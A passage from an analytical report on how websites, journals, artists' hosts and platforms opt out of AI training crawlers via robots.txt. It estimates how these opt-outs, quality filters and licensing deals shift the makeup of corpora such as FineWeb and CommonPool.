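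The hope of a licensing deal could also explain some of the political gap. When Tani was reporting in 2024, OpenAI had signed deals with establishment publishers, but no AI company had approached the Daily Wire. An outlet that expects no offer gives up little by letting crawlers in. However, the Daily Caller and the *Washington Examiner* blocked AI crawlers when partisan outlets had little prospect of a deal. Ponsford (2025) reported in *Meta signs raft of AI content licensing deals* that both later became Meta licensing partners, but so did Fox News, whose site BuzzStream found open to every crawler it checked. Those deals supply current news to Meta's assistant, so an outlet may not need to block training crawlers to get one.

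The evidence that paywalls explain blocking is weaker. The BBC and HuffPost blocked every crawler in BuzzStream's data, although HuffPost is free to read, as is the BBC in Britain. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues did not test whether a site's business model affects blocking, but they suggest studying it next, along with the organisation's size.

Ownership affects which outlets block AI crawlers. In 2024, Maher found that every title on the list linked to Rupert Murdoch blocked them, except Fox News. By November 2026, about 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers refused all bots by default, and Deck reports that many of these belonged to Murdoch's News Corp, including papers in Britain and Australia. In the study by Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues, the three sites that block the most crawlers, 54 each, belong to sister newspapers in Arkansas and Tennessee. The same researchers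 found 26 reputable sites that switched PerplexityBot from partial access to a full block in July 2024, a month after news reports that it ignored robots.txt. A single owner may well have made these changes, since so many sites made the same edit in one month.

Thousands of news sites probably represent far fewer separate decisions about blocking, although some owners set different policies for different publications. Maher found that Axel Springer blocked crawlers at Business Insider but admitted them at Politico, while the media company IAC blocked GPTBot at *People* but not at the Daily Beast. If newspaper chains own many of the sites that MBFC rates as reliable, a few head offices could change the blocking rate for reliable news by several percentage points. This makes the blocking percentages less certain than the number of sites suggests, and it doesn't explain why those owners chose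 to block.

A shortage of technical staff might explain why many misinformation sites have no robots.txt file, or have one that doesn't mention AI, but nobody has measured staffing directly. It is an unlikely explanation for Fox News, which can afford the staff to edit the file.

Direct evidence that an outlet wants to influence AI models comes mainly from the Daily Wire, which told Tani that it let crawlers in partly to keep AI from absorbing every bias of the establishment press. The Media Research Center, a conservative campaign group, shares the worry. In NewsBusters' *MRC Warns Trump Admin*, it complains that 59% of the media outlets in AI companies' training agreements lean left and 5% lean right. That complaint is about licences and doesn't show why any site leaves its robots.txt open. Politico also leaves its robots.txt open, and an executive there told Press Gazette that the redesign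 of its European site aimed to make the pages as readable to crawlers as possible.

Most misinformation sites don't mention AI crawlers in their robots.txt files, which allow any crawler they don't block. This looks more like neglect than a plan to shape what models learn, though a site with such a plan wouldn't need to mention the crawlers either.

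## What happened to the FineWeb corpus between 2020 and 2025

If reliable and moderate outlets refuse CCBot more often than other sites do, a corpus made from Common Crawl should now hold less of their text. FineWeb is a good place to check because Hugging Face, the AI company that built it, publishes a separate snapshot for each Common Crawl release and includes the web address and collection date of each piece of text. Anyone with a list of rated sites can therefore measure how much of a snapshot came from those sites.

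### Two snapshots, five years apart

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did this for the first FineWeb snapshot of 2020 and one from 2025, using MBFC's ratings and the audience scores from Twitter.

| Source of the text | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Outlets with high factual grades (MBFC) | 0.46% | 0.26% |
| Hyperpartisan right (MBFC) | 19.3% | 24.8% |
| Hyperpartisan left (MBFC) | 18.9% | 22.4% |
| Domains with hyperpartisan audiences | 27.7% | 31.0% |

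All four figures moved in the direction that uneven blocking predicts. The share from high-factual outlets changed most, falling by 43%. (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti give 41.3%, which doesn't follow from their rounded figures.) Both snapshots held more than 170 billion tokens. That fits the January 2020 and January 2025 snapshots, which Hugging Face's *FineWeb* page lists at 176.4 and 203.5 billion tokens. If these were the snapshots used, high-factual text shrank from about 810 million tokens to 530 million, a loss of 35%. Its share fell further because the later snapshot is larger.

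These percentages can't all be shares of the same total, and the paper doesn't state the denominators. If the MBFC figures for left and right were shares of all FineWeb, hyperpartisan outlets would have supplied 38% of the corpus in 2020. But when Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a similar corpus of 200 billion tokens by type of page in *Organize the Web*, news articles of every kind made up 9.0%. So the partisan figures are probably shares of the text from rated outlets, and the 27.7% is probably a share of the text from the roughly 15,200 domains with an audience score. The 0.46% is probably a share of the whole corpus, because MBFC rates many outlets as high-factual, and they could hardly supply less than half a percent of the text from rated outlets. On this reading, far less than a third of FineWeb is hyperpartisan.

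The paper's discussion section gives different figures, with hyperpartisan domains gaining 54.6% on the left and 43.5% on the right between the periods before and after 2023, and balanced domains losing 11.3%. These can't come from the same comparison as the rise from 27.7% to 31.0%. That rise is a gain of 12%, and two groups that each grew by more than 43% can't add up to a total that grew by 12%. If balanced and hyperpartisan domains together make up 100%, the discussion's figures imply a hyperpartisan share of 17% to 21% before 2023, well below 27.7%. These figures may pool many snapshots on each side of 2023, but the paper doesn't explain them. The smaller rise is safer to cite because the paper gives the shares behind it.

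### How large a shift blocking should produce

If blocking were the only change, a group's new share would be its old share times (1 − its blocking rate), divided by the sum of that product over all groups.

Suppose that neutral outlets supply 50% of the news in a corpus, and left-leaning and right-leaning outlets supply 25% each. In MBFC's groups, 58.0% of neutral outlets, 19.6% of left-leaning outlets and 4.1% of right-leaning outlets block GPTBot. Multiplying each group's share of the news by the fraction of its outlets that don't block gives 50 × 0.420 = 21.0, 25 × 0.804 = 20.1 and 25 × 0.959 = 24.0. These sum to 65.1, so about a third of the news is gone. Dividing each product by 65.1 gives that group's share of the remaining news. The last two columns of the table show this news as part of a larger corpus, assuming that it starts at 9.0% of the text, as in the corpus that Wettig and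 colleagues sorted, and that no other site blocks.

| Outlets | Share of news before | Share of news after | Share of corpus before | Share of corpus after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50% | 32% | 4.50% | 1.95% |
| Left-leaning | 25% | 31% | 2.25% | 1.87% |
| Right-leaning | 25% | 37% | 2.25% | 2.23% |
| All news | 100% | 100% | 9.00% | 6.05% |

Right-leaning outlets' share of the news rises from a quarter to more than a third, making them its largest group. Nearly all of this change comes from the loss of neutral news. Right-leaning outlets' share of the whole corpus falls very slightly, because they lose 4.1% of their text while the corpus loses 3.1%. Political text is a small part of training data by other counts too. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), politically engaged documents average 5.4% of the pretraining datasets.

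The same formula can be run on FineWeb's actual shares in 2020, to see whether blocking is a big enough cause.

| Source of the text | 2020 | 2025, if only blocking had changed | 2025, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| High factual grades | 0.46% | 0.24–0.27% | 0.26% |
| Hyperpartisan audiences | 27.7% | 30.4% | 31.0% |
| Hyperpartisan right (MBFC) | 19.3% | 31.0% | 24.8% |
| Hyperpartisan left (MBFC) | 18.9% | 25.5% | 22.4% |

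The first row uses the rates at which Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found reputable sites blocking CCBot in May 2024 and May 2025, and ignores the small losses elsewhere in the corpus. The other rows use GPTBot blocking rates from September 2025 because Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't break down CCBot's by group. The formula's predictions are surprisingly close in the first two rows, but for MBFC's political labels it predicts roughly twice the shift that occurred.

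Blocking is therefore large enough to have caused the whole change, but this doesn't prove that it did. The calculation assumes that sites that block crawlers publish as much text as other sites, and that a block removes all of a site's text. The second assumption is not entirely true, because other sites quote text from sites that block crawlers. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) reports that a *New York Times* passage remained in a version of FineWeb-Edu that excluded the blocked sites, because unilad.co.uk had quoted it.

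### Other changes in the same five years

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti present the rise in hyperpartisan text "without inferring causation", and the dates alone justify that caution. More than three and a half of the five years had passed before OpenAI announced GPTBot in August 2023, and few reputable sites blocked any AI crawler before then. Two snapshots can't show whether the shift began in 2020 or at the end of 2023. Plotting the same shares month by month across FineWeb's more than one hundred snapshots would provide far better evidence, because it could show whether the trend changed in autumn 2023.

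It would also show how much the shares vary from one crawl to the next. Snapshot sizes certainly vary, and within 2020 they ranged from 134.7 billion tokens in February to 202.4 billion in September. They later fell 40%, from 252.0 billion in September and October 2023 to 152.4 billion in June 2025. Robots.txt blocks can't account for most of that drop, since they covered only 5–7% of the tokens in three similar corpora in April 2024. Common Crawl must have fetched fewer or different pages for other reasons, and any such change could favour one kind of site over another.

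Changes in filtering are a less likely cause. Hugging Face puts every snapshot through the same steps, and it had fixed the two processing errors listed in its changelog before Bouchaud and Ramaciotti published. However, according to the changelog, Hugging Face removed certain unnamed domains in January 2025 after receiving a cease-and-desist notice.

Some publishers have asked Common Crawl directly to delete their pages. PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims* describes emails in which a rights organisation asked Common Crawl, starting in July 2024, to remove its members' pages from the archive. That December, Common Crawl's attorney said the removal was about 50% complete. Other publishers were told that removal was 50%, then 70%, then 80% complete. Hugging Face had already released FineWeb's 2020 snapshots by April 2024, so these deletions would have reduced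 only the later snapshots. Publishers who demand deletion probably also block CCBot, which makes the effects of deletion and blocking hard to separate.

Common Crawl told a British government consultation that CCBot doesn't bypass paywalls, so a newspaper that put its articles behind one in 2021 would largely disappear from FineWeb even if it never changed its robots.txt. A newspaper that closed or cut its staff would also supply less text, and a partisan site could raise its share just by publishing more. The audience scores are from 2018, so they leave out every site launched since.

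High-factual text could also have lost share because the rest of the web grew, partly through AI-written text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran AI detectors on 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl releases and corrected for the detectors' errors. They estimate that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. Among English pages, the share was 32.8% and had risen by 10.8 percentage points a year since January 2025, which implies a starting share of about 16%.

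If all of those pages were additions to the web and none came from high-factual outlets, the outlets' share would have fallen from 0.46% to about 0.39% without any blocking, which is a third of the observed drop. This is an upper limit, because many of the pages are human writing edited by a model, or replace pages that people would have written anyway. About four fifths of the growth came from the least-linked sites, such as small businesses, local organisations and personal pages. National news outlets belong to better-linked groups, where AI text is less common.

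Together, dilution and blocking at the full rates would have left high-factual outlets with 0.20–0.23% of the corpus, below the 0.26% that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found. Either dilution was weaker than this or the blocks removed less text than the number of blocking sites suggests. Uneven blocking very probably contributed to the shift, given its size and direction, but nobody has measured how much it contributed.

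### Educational text

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also thought blocks might lower FineWeb's educational quality. They drew 10,000 pieces of text from every snapshot since 2015 and scored them from 0 to 5 with the model that Hugging Face uses to select FineWeb-Edu. The share of tokens scoring at least 3, the threshold for FineWeb-Edu, rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since.

This result counts against the view that opt-outs are removing the good text from the web. Because this model scores news articles below average, losing them would raise the share, but only to about 8.4%. AI-written explanations may have contributed to the rise, since they tend to read like textbook passages, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti didn't test for that. Some of the rise is also unrelated to the blocks, because the period "since 2022" includes more than a year and a half before the first wave of them.

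But some educational sites do block crawlers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti took 25,000 addresses from each FineWeb-Edu snapshot and checked whether CCBot could still fetch them in August 2025. Over 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from pages that their sites now block CCBot from fetching. The sample covered only the million most popular sites, which block more than others, so the figure for all of FineWeb-Edu is probably lower.

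Both findings can be true, because the average score doesn't depend on any particular page. If a medical site blocks CCBot and a hundred new study guides appear, the educational share may go up even if the guides don't cover what the medical site covered.

### Giving more weight to the sites that remain

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggest that developers could correct the skew by changing how often they sample each kind of site. Pollsters do something similar when many young people don't answer the phone, by giving more weight to those who do. The weight that restores a group to its old share is 1 ÷ (1 − blocking rate). This is 1 ÷ 0.42, or about 2.4, for neutral outlets, 1.24 for left-leaning outlets and 1.04 for right-leaning ones. In the invented example, these weights return the news to 50%, 25% and 25%.

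A developer can apply them in two ways. The first is to show the model each remaining neutral article 2.4 times on average. Some repetition does little harm, but Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *CuraWeb* that heavy repetition yields sharply diminishing returns. The second is to leave the neutral articles as they are and discard about half of the left-leaning text and more than half of the right-leaning text, which balances the news but leaves even less of it.

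Either way, the method assumes that the remaining outlets resemble the ones that left, which they probably don't. Reliable outlets block crawlers more often than unreliable ones, as Zhu (2026) confirmed among 9,611 publishers in *Selective Participation in the AI Data Commons*. If the same holds among neutral outlets, those still open to crawlers are on average less reliable, and a weight of 2.4 would amplify them. Weighting by reliability as well as leaning would help, but it can't recover what only the missing outlets reported. For example, if the only newspaper that covers a town's council has left, extra copies of another town's news can't replace that coverage.

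Reweighting is at least practical at scale. Wettig and colleagues labelled their corpus by 24 topics and 24 formats, then trained 512 very small models on different mixtures to predict which mixture would do best on two standard tests, one of broad knowledge and one of common sense. A larger model trained on the predicted mixture averaged 54.6% across nine tests, compared with 51.6% for one trained on the original proportions. But the predicted mixture cut news articles from 9.0% of the text to 3.1%. A developer who reweights to raise test scores has a reason to use less news, whether or not publishers block crawlers.

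### How quality filters compare

Opt-outs remove text before a developer sees it, and quality filters then discard far more. Li and colleagues, at the Chinese company Meituan, started with 184.9 billion Common Crawl documents and had 39.1 billion left after deleting exact copies and blacklisted sites. The usual hand-written rules, which reject pages for things like too few words or too many symbols, would have kept only 32.6% of those, while their own looser rules kept 87.3%. For FineWeb, Hugging Face had roughly 36 trillion tokens after basic filtering. Deduplication and further filters removed more than half of them, leaving the 15 trillion it released.

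Popular filters change the mix of text because they remove some kinds more than others, as Wettig and colleagues found by running two of them on the same corpus. The FineWeb-Edu filter favours text that a language model judged educational. The DCLM filter, from another open corpus project, favours text that resembles a reference set consisting mostly of conversations with GPT-4.

| Kind of text | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu filter | DCLM filter |
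|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Comment sections | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Essays, long reads and editorials | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |
| Politics, in any format | 7.9% | 8.5% | 12.4% |

In the invented example, opt-outs reduced news from 9.0% of the corpus to about 6%. The FineWeb-Edu filter has a slightly smaller effect. The DCLM filter has a much larger one, cutting the share of news reporting by more than half while raising the share of political text, so a model would learn more of its politics from essays and comment threads. This may matter as much as which newspapers block CCBot. The filters also narrow the range of subjects in a corpus. Li and colleagues found that the three largest topics make up 48.2% of FineWeb-Edu, compared with 26.5% of their own corpus.

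"Quality" in this sense doesn't mean accuracy either. Many filters learn it from examples such as Wikipedia, books and newswire. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) studied one of these, the GPT-3 filter, using articles from US high school newspapers. Such filters can favour writing typical of wealthier and more educated groups, according to *Language Models* (2023), a guide for newcomers, and their scores don't track whether a text is true. Filters sometimes also learn irrelevant features. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), a classifier learned to prefer short documents because its examples of good text were short.

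Filtering can increase the share of harmful text in a corpus. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) tested a quality classifier that removed 45% of all sentences but kept 69.3% of those that other methods had flagged as harmful. Deleting sentences at random would have kept only 55% of them. Hugging Face says it used hand-written rules for the main FineWeb corpus because quality classifiers tend to remove particular dialects, though it did use a classifier for FineWeb-Edu.

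Filters act only on the pages the crawler collects, so the effects of opt-outs and filtering multiply. If opt-outs had already cut news to 6% of a corpus, the DCLM filter would reduce it to about 2.6%. A developer can recover discarded pages by rerunning the filter with other settings, because those pages are still in the archive, but the archive doesn't contain articles that CCBot never fetched.

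## Scholarly publishers, artists and online communities

A newspaper usually owns its articles and runs its own site, so it decides both whether to block crawlers and whether to sell access. Most people who write or draw for the web can't make both decisions. Researchers sign rights over to publishers, artists rent space from hosting companies, and people who post on Reddit write on someone else's site.

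| Whose work | Who sets the robots.txt rules | Who can sell access for training |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | The journal's publisher, or the repository that holds a copy | Usually the publisher |
| Artists | Usually a hosting company | The artist, in principle |
| Members of online communities | The platform | The platform |

### Journals by rank

Better journals are more likely to block AI crawlers, as are more reliable news outlets. Viseur (2026), in *Risques et bénéfices des agents conversationnels pour l’accès profane aux connaissances scientifiques*, compared the robots.txt files of journals on two lists that he downloaded in autumn 2024. Beall's List names predatory journals, which publish papers for profit without rigorous peer review. The Norwegian Register, an official list, puts journals at level 0 (mostly non-scientific titles, such as popular magazines), level 1 (basic academic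 standards) or level 2 (the best). He also singled out the 50 web addresses that host the most journals. Most of these addresses belong to large publishers.

| Group of sites | Block GPTBot | Block Google-Extended | Block CCBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predatory journals | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Level 0 | 3.4% | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Level 1 | 7.0% | 5.3% | 5.4% |
| Level 2 | 27.4% | 17.9% | 15.1% |
| Largest platforms | 48.4% | 32.3% | 19.4% |

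The last row is less reliable than it looks. Its percentages fit a count of 31 sites, of which 15 blocked GPTBot and six blocked CCBot, so Viseur probably couldn't read the other sites' robots.txt files. (ScienceDirect, Elsevier's platform, returned an error when his script requested its file.) But the table counts each site once, whether it hosts one journal or several hundred, so the share of good journals on sites that block crawlers is probably well above the share of sites that do so.

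Neglect may explain part of the gap, as it may for misinformation sites. A quarter of the predatory sites had no robots.txt file, compared with a tenth of the level 2 sites. Updates to Beall's List ended in 2017, and critics have questioned how Beall chose the titles.

Viseur expects scraped corpora to over-represent poorly reviewed science, an effect he calls validation bias. He didn't measure it in any corpus, but the blocking rates he reports allow a rough estimate. If every site supplied the same amount of text, level 2 journals' blocking of CCBot would raise the weight of predatory journals relative to level 2 journals by 18% (1 ÷ 0.849). The increase would be 38% in OpenAI's own crawl.

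Paywalls probably matter more than either figure. The large publishers keep many of their articles behind paywalls, where crawlers can't read the full text, so blocking crawlers in robots.txt removes little more than the abstracts of those articles. Predatory journals make the whole paper free to read. Most of the imbalance in full text would therefore exist even if no publisher blocked GPTBot.

Robots.txt files also understate how many journals refuse AI bots. ImmuniWeb's *The Current State of Data Scraping on the Web* (2025) tested 34 leading journals and 37 research databases. It found that 25 of the journals and 27 of the databases blocked AI bots at the server, but only eight of those 25 journals also banned GPTBot in robots.txt. ImmuniWeb, which sells website security, counted sites that block unknown bots or anything that browses too mechanically, so some of these blocks may have nothing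 to do with AI.

### Which research stays open

A journal's block doesn't cover copies of its papers held elsewhere, and scientific papers are unusually well archived. The Pile, a training corpus that draws on Common Crawl, also includes two scientific collections. PubMed Central, an archive of medical papers, makes up 14.4% of the corpus by weight, and arXiv, a server for preprints (papers posted before peer review), makes up 9.0%. A medical paper in PubMed Central can therefore reach a model even if its journal blocks every crawler.

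These collections favour some fields over others. In *Analyse de l’impact des restrictions d’accès à l’information scientifique*, Viseur (2025) cites a finding by Larivière and colleagues that the social sciences depend far more on commercial publishers than physics does. Strong learned societies in physics kept control of much of the field's publishing. A corpus builder can therefore get recent physics from open sources more easily than recent sociology. This is inferred from how each field publishes, because nobody has measured blocking by field.

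Older papers are also less likely to be available for training, because arXiv goes back only to 1991 and many earlier papers have never been digitised. But commercial publishers' crawler blocks favour older papers, because Common Crawl's archive already holds many of their abstracts.

Funders also affect what is available. Some, notably the group behind Plan S, push the researchers they fund to publish in open-access journals, which anyone can read for free. The full text of this research should be easier for a crawler to find than that of work whose funder sets no such condition. But open-access sites can still block crawlers. Among non-predatory journals, 9.4% of the sites listed in the Directory of Open Access Journals blocked GPTBot, slightly more than the 7.5% for all non-predatory sites.

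Delta Think, a publishing consultancy, argues in *How much content can AI legally exploit?* that closed articles are easier for AI developers to use than open-access ones, though for a fee, because the publisher holds the copyright and can sell a licence. Many open licences require anyone who reuses the text to credit its author, and it's unclear how a model trained on millions of papers would do that.

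How much does a model lose if it learns its science from preprints? Probably not a great deal, at least in some fields. Viseur cites a study of computer science papers on arXiv that found published versions for nearly 80% of them, and another that found biomedical preprints only slightly worse reported than journal articles. A corpus of preprints is a much better substitute for the top journals than a corpus of predatory ones. (What happens to a model's medical knowledge when the blocked sites disappear is a separate matter, which experiments have tested directly.)

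### Repositories under load

Universities run repositories to give papers away, so they have no sales to protect. They block crawlers mostly because the crawlers overload their servers. The Confederation of Open Access Repositories (COAR) surveyed its members in April 2025 and received 66 responses, two thirds of them from North America and Europe (Shearer and Walk, 2025, *The impact of AI bots and crawlers on open repositories*). Over 90% of the repositories encountered AI bots regularly, often more than once a week, and many reported disruptions, according to Knowledgespeak, a publishing news service.

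Museums and archives have the same trouble. NISO's *Of AI Training Bots and Cultural Heritage* (2025) describes a survey of 43 galleries, libraries, archives and museums, 39 of which reported a recent increase in traffic. The researchers sent the survey to professional mailing lists, according to its page, GLAM-E Lab's *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* Institutions with a bot problem were surely more likely to answer both this survey and COAR's survey of its members, so neither shows how common the problem is.

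Robots.txt doesn't help much against these crawlers. The Open Scholarship Policy Observatory, a Canadian project, describes bots that give random names, arrive from large blocks of internet addresses and get stuck in loops, requesting thousands of links that don't work. Some repositories have therefore restricted automated access altogether, and Knowledgespeak notes that this has accidentally shut out the indexes and aggregators that help readers find papers.

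The same defences can shut out CCBot, which obeys robots.txt. Badly behaved bots then cause open corpora to lose text that the repository was willing to share, and those bots may well have taken it already. COAR's later guidance concludes that no single measure solves the problem. Goldenberg-Hart passed this guidance on to university libraries in *Dealing with AI Bots*.

Commercial publishers have another reason not to refuse every bot. A vendor's chief executive writes in the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen (2026) that some bots help readers discover papers and others fetch papers for a user. Publishers want to count those visits as usage, since many readers who would once have clicked through now get what they need from AI answers.

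### Selling journals to AI companies

AI companies will pay academic publishers for their content. Wiley, one of the largest, earned $40 million from AI licensing in fiscal 2025 and another $29 million in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, about 7% of that quarter's revenue, according to Publishers Weekly's *Wiley Touts AI Strengths in First Quarter Report* (2025). But its chief executive, Matthew Kissner, put AI revenue for all of fiscal 2026 at $49 million on the *Q4 2026 John Wiley & Sons Inc Earnings Call* (2026). If both figures count the same thing, the remaining nine months brought in only about $20 million. The income is uneven, as one would expect from selling a back catalogue, although Kissner told investors that recurring revenue was growing quickly.

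In October 2024, Roger Schonfeld of the research group Ithaka S+R wrote in The Scholarly Kitchen (2024) that small and medium-sized publishers had so far been unable to get licensing deals with AI companies. Wiley has since started a service, Nexus, that licenses other publishers' content along with its own. In Britain, the Publishers Association expects the number of publishers that license to AI companies to almost double within a year, according to a summary of its report in STM's *UK Publishers Association publishes comprehensive account of AI content licensing*.

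Authors mostly have no say in whether publishers supply their work for AI use. In *From Course Packs to AI*, Kohn and McKinnon (2026) examined the agreements that researchers sign with journals and found that some let the publisher put articles into AI products without telling the author or asking permission. They also found that signing an exclusive licence often leaves the author with much the same rights as transferring copyright. Digital Scholarship's *Publishers are Selling Papers to Train AIs* quotes a December 2024 report that some scholars were uneasy about deals made without their knowledge, and that a few publishers had begun to involve authors.

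Even a publisher that wanted to offer authors a choice would have to work out how. Ithaka S+R's *Generative AI Licensing Agreement Tracker*, which lists the public deals, notes that no standard terms have emerged. Its open questions include whether an author can opt out and how a retraction would reach a model already trained on the paper.

Licences weaken the case for validation bias, but only for companies that can afford them. A large developer can buy access to the level 2 journals that its crawler can't fetch, while a university group that trains an open model on Common Crawl has to rely on abstracts, preprints and papers from predatory journals. Viseur makes this point himself, and adds that some developers are alleged to have used pirated libraries of books and papers, which no robots.txt file could have prevented.

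### Artists on hosted sites

Artists have more reason than most to object to AI training and less power to do anything about it. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 203 artists who share their work online. The paper calls them professional artists, although only two thirds described themselves that way. 87% earned some money from their art, and more than half expected AI-generated art to affect their careers significantly or severely.

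Over 97% of the artists surveyed wanted a way to keep AI crawlers off their sites. But 59% had never heard of robots.txt, and after reading a short explanation, three quarters of that group said they would probably use it. These figures may be too high for artists in general, because the researchers recruited through social circles and professional networks. Most of the artists who had taken any protective step already used Glaze, a tool that subtly alters images to stop models from copying an artist's style, and one of the researchers, Shawn Shan, helped develop it.

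Of the 38 artists who had their own website and already knew of robots.txt, 27 had never used it, most often because they didn't know how. Nine said they had no control over the file.

To see how common that was, Liu and colleagues collected 1,182 artists' websites from the directories of two American associations, one for concept artists and one for animators. Most of the sites used a handful of hosting services. The researchers then opened accounts with the main services to find out what customers could change.

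| Host | What the artist can change | Sites that disallow an AI crawler |
|---|---|---|
| Squarespace | One switch that refuses ten AI crawlers | 17% |
| Wix, paid version | The whole file | 0% |
| Wix, free version | Nothing | 0% |
| ArtStation | Nothing | 0% |
| Adobe Portfolio, Weebly | A setting for search engines only | 0% |
| Carbonmade | Nothing | 100% |

At the two hosts at the extremes, whether a site blocked AI crawlers had little to do with the artist's wishes. Every Carbonmade site blocked GPTBot and CCBot because Carbonmade's default robots.txt file did. Nobody with a paid Wix site had edited the file, though all of them could have. The researchers tried editing it and found the interface confusing.

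Squarespace gives artists an easy way to opt out, but only 49 of its 293 artists had turned the switch on. That is far below the three quarters of surveyed artists who said they would use robots.txt. Many of the Squarespace artists may not have known about the switch, though people also often fail to do what they say they will. Squarespace promises in the switch's label that the site "won't be scanned to train AI models", but doesn't mention robots.txt or say which crawlers are covered. The switch only edits the robots.txt file, so a crawler that ignores the file can still scan the site.

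Of the artists who learned about robots.txt from the survey, 77% doubted that AI companies would respect it. They were too pessimistic about most of the big training crawlers. Liu and colleagues set up two test sites whose robots.txt files disallowed AI crawlers and monitored them for six months from September 2024. GPTBot, ClaudeBot, CCBot and four others read the file and stayed out, while ByteDance's Bytespider read it and crawled the sites anyway. The artists' distrust was more justified for small apps. Of 23 third-party crawlers that ChatGPT add-ons used to load pages, 20 never requested robots.txt.

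A host can also refuse bots at the server. ArtStation and Carbonmade put a captcha-like test in front of automated visitors, so ArtStation portfolios have more protection than their robots.txt files provide. The host makes this decision too. Artists who dislike a host's policy can move, but they lose any audience that doesn't follow them. Some in the survey had left Instagram for Cara, a network they thought protected them better.

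### Images that developers fetch by address

Even a well-written robots.txt file often fails to protect pictures, because of the way image collections work. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, studied CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned images used to train image generators and models that interpret pictures. Its makers searched Common Crawl's pages for image links and published a list of the pictures' addresses and captions, but not the pictures themselves. Anyone who wants to train on CommonPool runs a program that downloads whatever is at each address.

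Suppose an illustrator blocks GPTBot, ClaudeBot and CCBot in 2024. Her pictures are already on the list because CCBot crawled her pages before then. In 2025, a developer downloads the pictures on the list with a program that doesn't use any of those names, so her rules don't apply to it. Only a rule against all robots would apply, and that would also remove her from Google.

Very few sites block every robot. Lee and colleagues checked robots.txt for about 1.1 million English-captioned images from the 50 domains that supply the most. Nearly half the images came from hosts that fully blocked GPTBot, but under 2% came from hosts that used the asterisk to block all robots. The developer's program could fetch almost all the images without breaking a rule that applied to it.

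The illustrator's file may not cover her own pictures. Over 45% of the images from those 50 domains sat on content delivery networks or website-hosting services, which store files for other people's sites. A rule on her site doesn't apply to a copy on Amazon's servers. CommonPool leaves out the address of the page where each picture appeared, so a conscientious developer can't check that page for her wishes either.

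Some owners put their refusal in the image itself. Lee and colleagues found watermarks on 11% of a random sample of 955 images, and copyright notices in the caption, image or file data of about 2.6% of the English-captioned images they could download. They project that 122 million images in the whole collection carry such notices. Few images had more than one kind of notice, so a filter that checked for only one kind would miss most of the others. Watermarks are also hard to detect automatically. One detector was 97% accurate on a standard test, but most of its detections on ordinary web images were false because it mistook other text for watermarks.

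A copyright notice isn't necessarily a refusal of AI training, and photographers who set their cameras to add one years ago can't have had that use in mind. A ban on scraping in a site's terms of service isn't necessarily a refusal either. About 60% of the images from the top domains came from hosts whose terms forbid scraping, but only 3% came from hosts whose terms also mention AI.

### Posts on community platforms

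Every post on Reddit is on one domain, so one employee at the company can withdraw them all from AI training in an afternoon by editing a single robots.txt file. If a million people kept personal blogs instead, withdrawing their writing would take a million separate decisions, and most of the bloggers would never get round to it. A platform can sell its users' posts just as easily, because users grant it a broad licence when they sign up and it doesn't need to ask them again.

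Reddit agreed to supply posts to Google and OpenAI in 2024, and that summer changed its robots.txt file to refuse crawlers by default. 404 Media's *The Backlash Against AI Scraping Is Real and Measurable* cites Reddit as an example of a site that lets some AI companies scrape under contract and restricts the rest. Users had no vote on the sale and can exempt their own posts only by deleting them. The restriction most affects open corpora like FineWeb, which lose new Reddit threads that Google and OpenAI still receive. Developers who use the DCLM filter would notice the loss more than most, because the filter strongly favours comment sections.

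Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow, instead dropped its rules against GPTBot around the time of a deal with OpenAI. Its sites were among 484 that Liu and colleagues found had dropped such rules between August 2023 and October 2024. Some users protested by deleting or defacing their best answers, and moderators restored the text and suspended several of the users. Their legal position was weak because contributors publish under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse an answer with credit and on the same terms. The company had also released copies of the whole archive for years, and a user who deleted an answer in 2024 couldn't withdraw those copies.

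In September 2023, Tony Stubblebine, chief executive of the blogging platform Medium, announced that it would refuse AI training by default on its writers' behalf. He said AI companies had neither asked writers for consent nor offered them credit or compensation. Many writers probably agreed, but any who wanted chatbots to learn from their essays couldn't edit Medium's robots.txt, just as Reddit users couldn't edit Reddit's.

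Robots.txt hardly matters for Facebook and Instagram users, because the owner, Meta, trains models itself. Meta's rules bar outsiders from collecting posts without permission, while Meta trains its own AI on adults' public posts. In 2025 it gave users in the European Union a form for objecting, as data protection law there requires, but it gave American users no equivalent.

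## Languages and platform defaults on five national webs

Hosting companies decide whether to opt out of AI crawling for shopkeepers, builders and village clubs, as they do for artists. On two of the five national webs that Lawenda surveyed in October 2026, a single shop platform's setting produced most of the opt-outs he found. Lawenda, who works at a supercomputing centre in Poznań, crawled every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain that Common Crawl had recorded from July to September. About 3.4 million sites responded, and he tried to determine who had written each opt-out. He uses the term "delegated consent" for an opt-out that a platform sets for its customers.

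Lawenda compared each robots.txt file with the templates of known vendors, the companies that supply shop software, hosting or network services, to find out who wrote it. He classed an opt-out as a vendor default if the vendor's template refuses AI training unless the site owner changes it, and as a vendor option if the owner has to switch the refusal on. Identical files that appeared on several sites but matched no template probably came from a plugin or a copied list. He counted everything else as an individual file.

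| National web | Sites that opt out | Opt-outs set by vendor defaults | What national law requires of an online opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic | 3.82% | 78% | Machine-readable means |
| Slovakia | 2.94% | 71% | No particular form |
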